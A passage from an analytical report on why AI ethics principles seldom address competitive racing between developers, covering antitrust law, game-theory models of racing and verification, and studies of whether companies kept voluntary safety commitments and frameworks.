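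A company's lawyers may advise against a pause even if they expect to win in court. Plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses. For example, if a court found that a pause had cost 10 million subscribers $20 each, the companies would owe $600 million, triple the subscribers' $200 million loss. Customers and state attorneys general can also sue when federal officials choose not to.

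Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers filed a proposed class action in September 2026, arguing that a joint slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They don't object to each company slowing down alone. As evidence of coordination, they cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The case shows that a sentence about racing can be used in an antitrust complaint, although a court may not find it incriminating.

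### Proposed exemptions, and what antitrust can explain

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, and the longer paper discuss several ways to reduce the legal risk:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees the rule of reason for many joint research projects and can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would need a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.
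- Congress could copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a version for the risks of frontier models. The draft covers exchanges of information and assistance, so it isn't obvious that it would protect a pause.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024. New guidelines could promise to judge safety work under the rule of reason, but they wouldn't stop private lawsuits.
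- Companies could describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy, but he considers this the least likely solution in the near term. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

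Antitrust law explains only part of the silence. It gives a company good reason not to write "we and our competitors will slow down together", but almost no reason to avoid a unilateral commitment such as "we will not shorten our tests because a competitor has released a model". It also can't explain why governments don't mention racing, since a government doesn't violate the Sherman Act by publishing principles.

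OpenAI's Charter is an awkward case for this explanation because it publicly promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it, despite the legal risk. Felstead thinks the promise to stop competing might be lawful by itself, since OpenAI could do that alone. Assistance would presumably require the rival's consent, and the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to limit output.

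### The conventions of the genre

Principles usually govern the conduct of one organisation. A company can promise to test its own models, but it can't promise that there won't be a race, because a race arises from the conduct of several organisations. A principle on the subject might also seem futile. Felstead points out that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking all labs to pause attracted tens of thousands of signatures, yet no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

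Hagendorff gives the closest published version of this explanation. He observes that the most common topics in guidelines, such as privacy and fairness, are those for which engineers have or could develop technical solutions. Guidelines tend to treat an AI system as an isolated object that experts can improve, and often neglect the wider circumstances in which people build it.

This explanation fits Microsoft's and Amazon's lists well. But if genre were the main reason, documents addressed to many organisations should mention racing more often. The OECD Recommendation and the Bletchley Declaration don't mention it, and neither do the tenets of the Partnership on AI, which several direct competitors wrote for themselves. The OpenAI Charter does warn of a race, even though it sets out the principles of a single organisation. An organisation can also make rules about how it responds to competitors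 without claiming to control them.

The 84 guidelines that Jobin and colleagues collected would allow a better test. If genre matters, guidelines addressed to several groups should mention racing more often than otherwise similar guidelines addressed to people within the issuer's own sphere.

### The need for agreement

If negotiators drop whatever one party dislikes, joint declarations should omit competitive racing, and documents with a single author should be more likely to mention it. The joint government texts, from the OECD's to New Delhi's, fit this explanation.

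*Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes a related but more pessimistic argument, that competitive thinking leaves international coordination with "toothless declarations of principle". On this view, the race itself causes the silence. Delegates delete the sentence about racing, and governments that intend to win also reject any text that might slow them down, so what they sign is bound to be vague.

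Either version of the consensus explanation leaves a lot unexplained. China's 2019 principles and Google's needed no outside approval, and Asilomar's Race Avoidance principle passed despite the 90% approval rule. The need for consensus is probably enough to keep racing out of a summit declaration, but not out of documents like these.

### Timing

Many well-known principles date from before November 2022, when the release of ChatGPT set off an obvious commercial race, so they could hardly have described it. If timing were the main explanation, later documents would mention racing more often than earlier ones.

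The twenty documents compared earlier do not support the idea that authors began to mention racing once it became obvious. Five of the ten that first appeared before ChatGPT mention a race, compared with two of the nine that appeared afterwards. (Microsoft's list has no date.) The Beijing Principles and the California resolution were included partly because they mention a race, and without them the pre-ChatGPT figure is three of eight. These numbers are far too small to show a decline.

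The idea of competitive racing was also available early. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) in November 2017, before Google or the OECD had published any principles. The paper already described industry research groups competing for a limited pool of talent, and countries, such as China, that had announced plans to lead the world in AI. Timing may explain why a company writing about biased algorithms in 2018 left out racing, but it doesn't explain why the OECD added nothing about it in 2024.

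### Prudence

An author might also leave racing out for fear of encouraging it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh separately assess the risks of talking about an AI race and of having one, and warn that either might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. To encourage collaboration, they look for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI.

Suppose China's government mainly wants to use AI in factories, but American officials keep announcing a race to build superintelligence. Chinese officials may conclude that the United States expects a decisive advantage and start a project of their own, which then seems to confirm what the Americans said. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. A recent collection of essays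 from Cambridge University, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, also warns that talk of a race can become self-fulfilling.

There is a little evidence that talk of a race has effects. Transformer recounts a meeting in Shanghai around the time the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said the plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only an anecdote, but it describes the kind of harm Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind. Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the story of a race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction".

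This is mainly an argument against treating AI as a contest, and a much weaker one against warning about racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves warn about it. A warning might do some harm, since a company that reads about rivals skipping tests could decide to skip its own. But a call for teams to cooperate, such as Asilomar's, seems unlikely to frighten anyone into going faster.

China, the United States and Google all describe AI as a contest in documents other than their principles. Even the Future of Life Institute, which might be expected to worry about such talk, wrote of an out-of-control race in 2023. Prudence can't be why these better-known authors kept quiet in their principles, because prudent authors would avoid race talk everywhere, though it may have influenced individual researchers who helped draft principles.

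### Are the authors who mention racing any less self-interested?

Companies may also have selfish reasons to mention racing. The usual accusation is regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors rather than to protect the public. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, says this is like the makers of new drugs designing an approval process for generic drugs that is so expensive that no generic reaches the market. Miller thinks Dario Amodei's calls for compulsory safety testing would favour Anthropic in a similar way, because a ten-person start-up couldn't afford to comply.

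Compliance can burden small companies more than large ones. A $5 million annual compliance bill would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 billion, and half the revenue of one with sales of $10 million. But the burden depends on who has to comply. If a law covers only frontier developers, most start-ups pay nothing, and the accusation is then mainly about the few companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

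In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse. But Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which Karpf thinks is winning the race and isn't worried enough to delay selling its shares. One proposal would place outside evaluators inside each AI company. Karpf expects these evaluators either to be paid by people with a stake in Anthropic's success, or to earn so much less than its staff that they end up applying for jobs there. Karpf argues that similar supervisors work in banks only because governments require them and can impose large fines.

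This is convincing about the evaluators. It is less clear why coordination with China, another of Amodei's proposals, would help Anthropic more than OpenAI.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology and was the White House's "AI czar" until March 2026, also objects. Karpf wants the government to do more, but Sacks thinks that market pressure and product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products, are enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for antitrust law to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed any approval process that would replace product liability. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that fear of AI "is becoming a panic".

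The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

Sacks is right that a broad exemption would be easy to abuse, and Felstead would presumably agree. But his advice to the companies was that the easiest way not to build superintelligence "is for you to agree not to ...", and Section 1 may forbid competitors from making that kind of agreement. The subscribers filed their lawsuit five days after Constantin's article appeared.

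The lawsuit also supports the companies' best defence, that talking about racing has harmed them. Their critics in court are using statements about competitive pressure against them, and the companies' request for an exemption has annoyed the administration. Amodei can't have been wholly surprised by the lawsuit, since Huamani notes that his essay acknowledged possible antitrust problems.

However, making a sacrifice doesn't prove that a company is sincere. Companies that want protective rules also pay lobbyists and regard the money as an investment. A sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity if the company would accept it even without getting the rules it wants. Anthropic's delay of more than a month in training a model partly meets this test, though the company spent the time protecting its own technology from theft.

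Regulatory capture is also a poor explanation for the earlier warnings. OpenAI had no commercial product when it published its Charter in 2018, and Anthropic had barely begun to sell Claude when it published *Core Views*. The Future of Life Institute and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence weren't market leaders. The explanation fits the calls of 2026 much better, because by then the companies making them had a lead to protect.

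### Which explanations the evidence can separate

| Explanation | Where it fits best | Hardest case for it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Company lists | Montreal Declaration, whose authors had no product to protect |
| Antitrust law | The lack of joint promises by companies | Government principles, which carry no antitrust risk |
| Genre | Short lists about products, such as Microsoft's | OECD Recommendation, which is addressed to many organisations |
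| Need for agreement | Summit declarations | China's 2019 principles, which needed no other country's approval |
| Timing | Early lists about fairness and privacy | New Delhi declaration, from 2026 |
| Prudence | Perhaps a few researchers and nonprofits | China and the United States, which write openly about winning |

Timing and prudence are the weakest explanations. The other four are harder to tell apart because several of them often predict the same silence. Microsoft's six headings would look the same whether its staff were protecting the company, following legal advice, copying the usual format or thinking only about current products.

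The tenets of the Partnership on AI don't mention racing, which is weak evidence for self-interest or antitrust law over genre. Because the tenets apply to several competitors at once, the genre explanation would lead us to expect a mention of racing, while the other two would lead us to expect silence. The Montreal Declaration also leaves racing out, but it supports the genre explanation, because the people who wrote it had no products and little antitrust risk. One case on each side is too little evidence to choose between the explanations.

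Self-interest is easier to separate from antitrust law as an explanation. A company can lawfully promise on its own not to shorten its tests when a competitor moves ahead, but the standard company lists don't include that promise either, so fear of an antitrust suit can't be the whole reason for the silence. The legal explanation would look even weaker if Congress passed an exemption for safety pauses and companies still avoided joint promises.

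Even a government text that hasn't yet been negotiated, such as Burnham's proposal, can't settle why governments rarely mention racing, because its drafters may have anticipated objections. Earlier drafts would help, particularly if they showed which department deleted a sentence about competition.

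## What game theory says a promise about racing can change

A company could lawfully promise never to shorten its safety tests in response to a rival moving ahead. Whether the promise would slow a race depends on what the company would gain by breaking it and how rivals would react to it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make both conditions precise.

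### When speed pays whatever the rival does

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or fast with their next model. The scores below are invented. They show how good each outcome is for A and then for B, counting everything that developer cares about, such as profit, reputation and the risk of a disaster.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
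| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 2 by being fast and 1 by being careful. A does better by being fast either way, and so does B. So both are fast and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If both developers publish principles that condemn racing, none of the scores change. Even if A believes B's principles, A's best response to a careful rival is still to be fast. A promise could work if breaking it carried a large enough penalty, because the penalty would change A's best response. For example, if a backlash from customers and staff took 1.5 points off the score of any developer that broke its promise, being careful would give a developer the higher score whatever its rival did.

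### When care pays if the rival is careful too

In the second example, two careful developers get 4 each. A developer that moves fast while the other is careful gets only 3, perhaps because it takes the risk of disaster more seriously.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A is fast | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now wants to do whatever B does. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *q*, being careful is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) on average, or 1 + 3*q*. Being fast is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. So being careful is at least as good as being fast when *q* is at least one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone.

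Here a public statement can change what happens. If A thought B was 40% likely to be careful, A would be fast. If B's principles raised that to 60%, A would be careful, even without an inspector or a fine. Askell and colleagues cite the Asilomar AI Principles as an example of a document that can help developers "stabilize their expectations" about one another.

However, a developer that intends to be fast would still like its rival to be careful, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. This gives it good reason to publish the same principles as an honest developer, so A shouldn't assume the principles are sincere. A statement is more convincing if a developer that intends to be fast would lose by making it, for instance because it lets outsiders watch the tests.

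Changing the payoffs can also help. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, larger gains from cooperating, smaller losses for a developer that cooperates alone, smaller gains from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a worse outcome if nobody cooperates. The second example can illustrate the third. If a government bought only from careful developers, and this raised the score for being careful alone from 1 to 1.5, A would need to think B only 33% likely to be careful, down from 50%. Askell and colleagues also say that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would solve a stag hunt, but not every change that solves a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma.

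### A conditional promise and the chance of getting caught

In the first example, a developer that promises to be careful whatever its rivals do risks a payoff of 1. It might prefer a competitor-contingent commitment, which applies only if its rivals take comparable care. Anthropic has reportedly taken this approach by making any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry.

Suppose A and B each promise to be careful as long as the other is. If A secretly cheats, B finds out with probability *p* and speeds up too, which leaves both with 2. If B doesn't find out, A gets 4. Cheating therefore gives A 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 2*p*, on average, while keeping the promise gives A 3. So A does at least as well by keeping the promise if *p* is at least one half.

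That calculation assumes A is sure that B will keep the promise. If B might cheat, A needs some confidence in B as well as a good chance of catching B. When B cheats, A gets 2 if it finds out and 1 if it doesn't, or 1 + *p* on average. A should keep its promise if it thinks the probability that B will do so is at least (1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Average score from cheating on an honest rival | Confidence in the rival needed |
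|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 100% |
| 60% | 2.8 | 67% |
| 75% | 2.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 11% |

Verification thus turns the first example into something like the second, so statements of intent begin to matter. Better checks reduce how much the developers have to trust each other. By this reasoning, a principle that explained what rivals could inspect would be more useful than one that condemned racing more strongly.

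The required chance of detection rises with the temptation to cheat. If being fast alone were worth 6 instead of 4, the chance would have to be at least 75%. False alarms raise it too. With that payoff back at 4, if checks wrongly flagged an honest developer 20% of the time, keeping the promise would be worth only 2.8, and the checks would have to catch at least 60% of cheats, even between developers who fully trusted each other.

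A conditional promise has another weakness. If both developers are fast from the start, neither has broken it.

### How dangerous racing has to look

We can't tell from developers' public statements which example is closer to reality. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote Demis Hassabis, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both answers fit either example, because in both the developers would rather all be careful than all be fast. The examples differ in what a developer would do if its rivals paused and it could secretly carry on.

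*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, argues that what a promise about racing can change depends on the danger. It assumes that a developer who builds superintelligence alone either wins or causes a disaster for everyone, and that a joint pause scores zero. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone breaks even at a 10% chance of disaster, since 0.9 × 1 equals 0.1 × 9. Above 10%, the race is a stag hunt. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%.

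This is a useful correction to the common claim that AI companies are trapped. But their choices depend on how the people in charge see the odds and the value of winning. One commenter on the essay objected that a leader might expect superintelligence to cure ageing, and so would have a strong personal reason to win. Rivals may also disagree about the risk. If A puts it at 20% and B at 2%, B may prefer to be fast whatever A does, and A, knowing this, has no reason to wait.

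Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) found a similar dependence on risk in *To regulate or not*, which models developers who copy whichever strategies earn the most. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast but may lose everything in a disaster. In a short race, where the final prize is worth far more than anything earned on the way, the outcome falls into one of three zones. The percentages are for *s* = 1.5.

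| Chance of disaster for an unsafe developer | What is best for developers as a group | What they end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/*s* (33%) | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Between the two thresholds | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 1 − 1/(3*s*) (78%) | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation to enforce safety helps only in the middle zone. If we ignore the small sums earned along the way, their payoffs make this zone a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 67% and a stag hunt above that. At a risk of 78%, a developer does better by being safe if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be safe, the same threshold as in the second example.

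They also tried a conditional strategy, which starts out safe and then copies the rival's last move. This didn't change the outcome of short races, presumably because someone wins the prize before retaliation can do much harm. In long races, safe and conditional strategies did much better, and when the risk was low, the concern was too much caution.

The advice against regulating low-risk races has a large caveat, which is that "best" here means best for the average developer. Han and colleagues did check what happens when the racers share the damage from a disaster, but their comparison leaves out harm to the public. A race could therefore be in the bottom zone for developers and still be bad for everyone else.

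### Rivals, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far teams would cut safety to finish first. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. The teams also have a level of enmity, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

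If the maximum capability is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster for two teams with full enmity and 80% for five. If two teams have half the enmity, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. A believable promise to share the benefits of winning could therefore reduce the danger even if it didn't mention speed, because teams would mind losing less.

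If the two bitter rivals learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a competitor close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This doesn't show that verification would backfire, because the teams in this model choose their safety level once and make no promises for anyone to check. They can use the information to decide how much safety to give up, but not to punish a cheat later. Real inspections could help rivals punish cheating but also encourage them to cut safety, since someone who checks whether a company is keeping its word may also learn how far ahead it is.

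In recent models, more competitors make things worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off.

This also limits what a unilateral commitment can do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing top human experts. The period lasts 18 months if the companies race and 69 months under a common rule. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, so much of the danger remains. The 18 months come from a forecasting group's illustrative scenario, so Gan's figures are not predictions.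 The gap between one company's restraint and a common rule is still worth taking seriously, because restraint has some effect on rivals in this model, unlike in the first example.

### Penalties for breaking a promise

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to the earlier model, in which developers imitate one another. Before a race, two developers can agree to be safe, and the agreement stands only if both accept. A developer that refuses can be unsafe without punishment, but one that agrees and then cheats is slowed down, either by the other developer, which also slows itself down by punishing, or by an outside institution.

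With effective penalties, this worked well across all three zones. When the risk was low, most developers openly declined to promise and accepted the risk. At moderate risk, the most successful developers were those who promised, kept their word and punished cheats. At high risk, developers acted safely without an agreement. Punishing all unsafe work, whether or not the developer had promised to be safe, could suppress risk-taking even where it would have benefited developers as a group.

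When punishment was weak, some developers made the promise and broke it. This result is the most relevant to AI principles because they seldom include any penalty. One company would also probably struggle to punish another in practice. In the model, a punisher might give up 0.3 units of speed to cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, but a company has few lawful ways to slow a rival that much. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's reputation or using legal contracts, though contracts between competitors to restrain development could violate antitrust law. Punishment by an outside institution seems more realistic.

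In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) tested whether it matters that some developers have more influence than others. They simulated networks in which a few developers had many connections and most had few. Unsafe behaviour was much less common than when everyone was equally connected, and they suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a minority of participants. This may be true of the thousands of firms that build products with AI. It applies less clearly to frontier developers, because the simulated populations had at least 100 members, while there are only a handful of frontier developers and nearly all of them compete with one another. The simulated developers were unequal in their connections, so the result also doesn't show what happens when one developer is richer or further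 ahead.

### How long cheating can stay hidden

The closest published match to the verification problem is a model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) of two firms that can change speed at any moment. Each firm's profits rise with its own capabilities and fall with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Pacing, in this model, means going no faster than safety research allows.

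When the firms can see each other's progress, there are three possible situations:

- If the risk is low, the firms race, and they earn more that way than they would by pacing together.
- If it is intermediate, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves, as in the second example.
- If it is high, pacing can sustain itself but constant racing can't, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

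A promise is most useful in the middle case. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both benefit. If the rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed down. The loss is only about 1.5%, but a firm that cares solely about profit would still race if it expected its rival to keep racing.

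Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its progress until it releases a model. If firms doing safety research advance at half of full speed, a firm that cheats for a year before its rival notices gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed progress. At intermediate risk, pacing can last only if firms notice cheating soon enough, and even then they may race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as those from the research group METR, could help firms notice cheating sooner.

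But faster detection doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that can't start again once they stop. In this model, Fudenberg and Koh found that faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. When trust is moderate, this can undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once.

### What the models leave out

Askell and colleagues, who all listed OpenAI as their employer, admit that their analysis is too simple in several ways. Companies choose how much to spend on safety, not just whether to be "careful" or "fast", and some may underinvest by mistake. It may also be unclear whether a company has broken an agreement, so a rival can't tell when to retaliate. A promise to spend eight weeks on specified tests avoids the ambiguity of a promise to test "thoroughly".

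Most of these models also assume that developers are in equal positions and decide by unemotional calculation, but the players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* took more risks when they were behind. A conditional promise may therefore be most likely to break when one company has just fallen behind, even if the chance of detection hasn't changed. Nearly all the models also assume that safety work slows a developer down. If careful testing also produced a better product, as some supporters of the Asilomar principles hoped, the reward for speed would shrink and a promise would be easier to keep.

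Which of the two examples fits frontier AI depends partly on how bad the companies think a disaster would be, how much a few months' lead is worth, and how quickly they could detect a rival's secret progress. A lead is much more tempting if a company can use its AI to build still better AI and pull further ahead than if competitors can catch up within weeks.

Conditional promises are also more credible when companies expect to keep competing, because developers that release several models a year can respond to a broken promise in the next round. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round. A company that thought its next model would decide the race would have little reason to fear what its rivals did afterwards.

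## Studies of whether written codes and commitments are kept

Few companies have promised anything about racing, so it is hard to study directly whether they keep such promises. Researchers have instead studied a professional code of ethics, promises that companies made to governments, and companies' own safety frameworks. Their results are a rough guide to how much we could expect from a sentence about competitors in a set of AI principles.

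### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, has had a code of ethics since 1972, which it intends as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code has that effect. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

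Everyone then responded to the same 11 short scenarios by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Most came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online. In one, a developer could either take code home on a personal drive or stay late at the office to finish the work. Among the professionals, 84% chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code of ethics.

McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between people who saw the code and people who didn't on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or professionals, but the study was small and could have missed a modest effect. On a vignette about collecting user data, 28% of the students who saw the code picked the first of the two actions, compared with 44% of those who didn't. Among professionals, the figures were 31% and 39%. With 11 vignettes and so few participants, gaps like these could easily be due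 to chance.

The control group had also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a brief appeal to ethics. Participants only reported what they would do, without pressure from a manager or deadline to act unethically. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no significant effect. In a 2018 NC State press release, Murphy-Hill still called maintaining the code "an admirable thing for ACM to do".

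One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards would have written such software, while students who didn't mention it were more willing. Knowledge of the scandal wasn't randomly assigned, so the students who had it may have been more careful people already. But if examples work better than rules, a principle about racing might achieve more by describing a real release that went wrong than by condemning haste in general.

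### The White House commitments

A company that breaks a promise to a government risks more embarrassment than a developer who forgets a code of ethics. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments under the principles of safety, security and trust. The commitments include attacking their own models to find weaknesses, sharing information about risks, and marking AI-generated audio and images.

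In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

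The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model without permission. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

The 16 companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes this as the area of highest commitment, but nine of the companies made no audio or image models and mostly got the points because they had nothing to mark. The other seven averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Without the four indicators for marking content, the overall average falls to about 46%.

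These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights but publishes nothing about it scores zero, the same as one that leaves them unprotected. Secrecy about security can be sensible, and only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. Some points were also easy to earn. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which any company selling a product would do anyway. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

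The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, which would require knowing what each company was doing before it signed. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 42.5% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing business.

None of the 30 indicators concerns competitive racing, though some cover sharing information or working with peers. However, the July 2023 version did make companies' duties depend partly on their competitors, because it covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If a rival released a stronger model a week before a company's launch, the company's model would no longer be covered, even though it was just as dangerous.

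This comes close to making a company's commitments depend on the race, though the drafters may only have wanted to exempt older and weaker models. In September the White House changed the comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model, so a rival's release no longer affected what the company had committed to do.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made a more demanding promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, defining the level of risk it considered intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

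The text doesn't mention competitors, so read literally, it commits a company to stop even if its rivals carry on. That commitment is far stronger than anything in the usual list of company principles.

Several companies did not publish the safety framework they had promised. At the deadline in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to keep some part of the promise. Stelling and colleagues later found frameworks from 12 companies and named six signatories without one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of 20 signatories without one, including all three Chinese signatories. The difference is probably IBM and Samsung, which appear on neither of Stelling and colleagues' lists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) links to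 a safety document from each of these two companies, so the count depends on whether those documents qualify as frameworks.

At least 30% of the signatories failed to keep a promise that had a deadline and that anyone could check. Writing a policy is also much easier than delaying a model, so this is a bad sign for promises to slow down.

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The standard was deliberately high, but a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%. The researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework.

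The studies scored only the text of companies' frameworks, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework. For example, xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results.

The frameworks are also weaker than what the companies promised in Seoul. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for pausing development, whereas the companies committed in Seoul to stop. Two companies weakened their frameworks further while the study was under way. xAI committed in February 2025 to having outsiders test its safeguards, but had dropped that commitment by August. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder for outsiders to tell who is responsible.

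The Seoul commitments allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained why. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for some of these changes, so the companies arguably broke the commitments by how they revised their frameworks, whether or not the revisions were good. When Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, in February 2026, it did explain its reasons at length.

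### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as documents. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies and 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. It used public material up to 3 June and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who led the drafting of the Beijing Principles, then gave letter grades in six areas. Each expert could choose how to weight the indicators, and not all of them graded every area. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

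No company did better than C+. The table compares the results with the two earlier studies.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 83% | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 (C or C+) |
| Google | 80% | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Microsoft | 83% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | 0.65 (F) |
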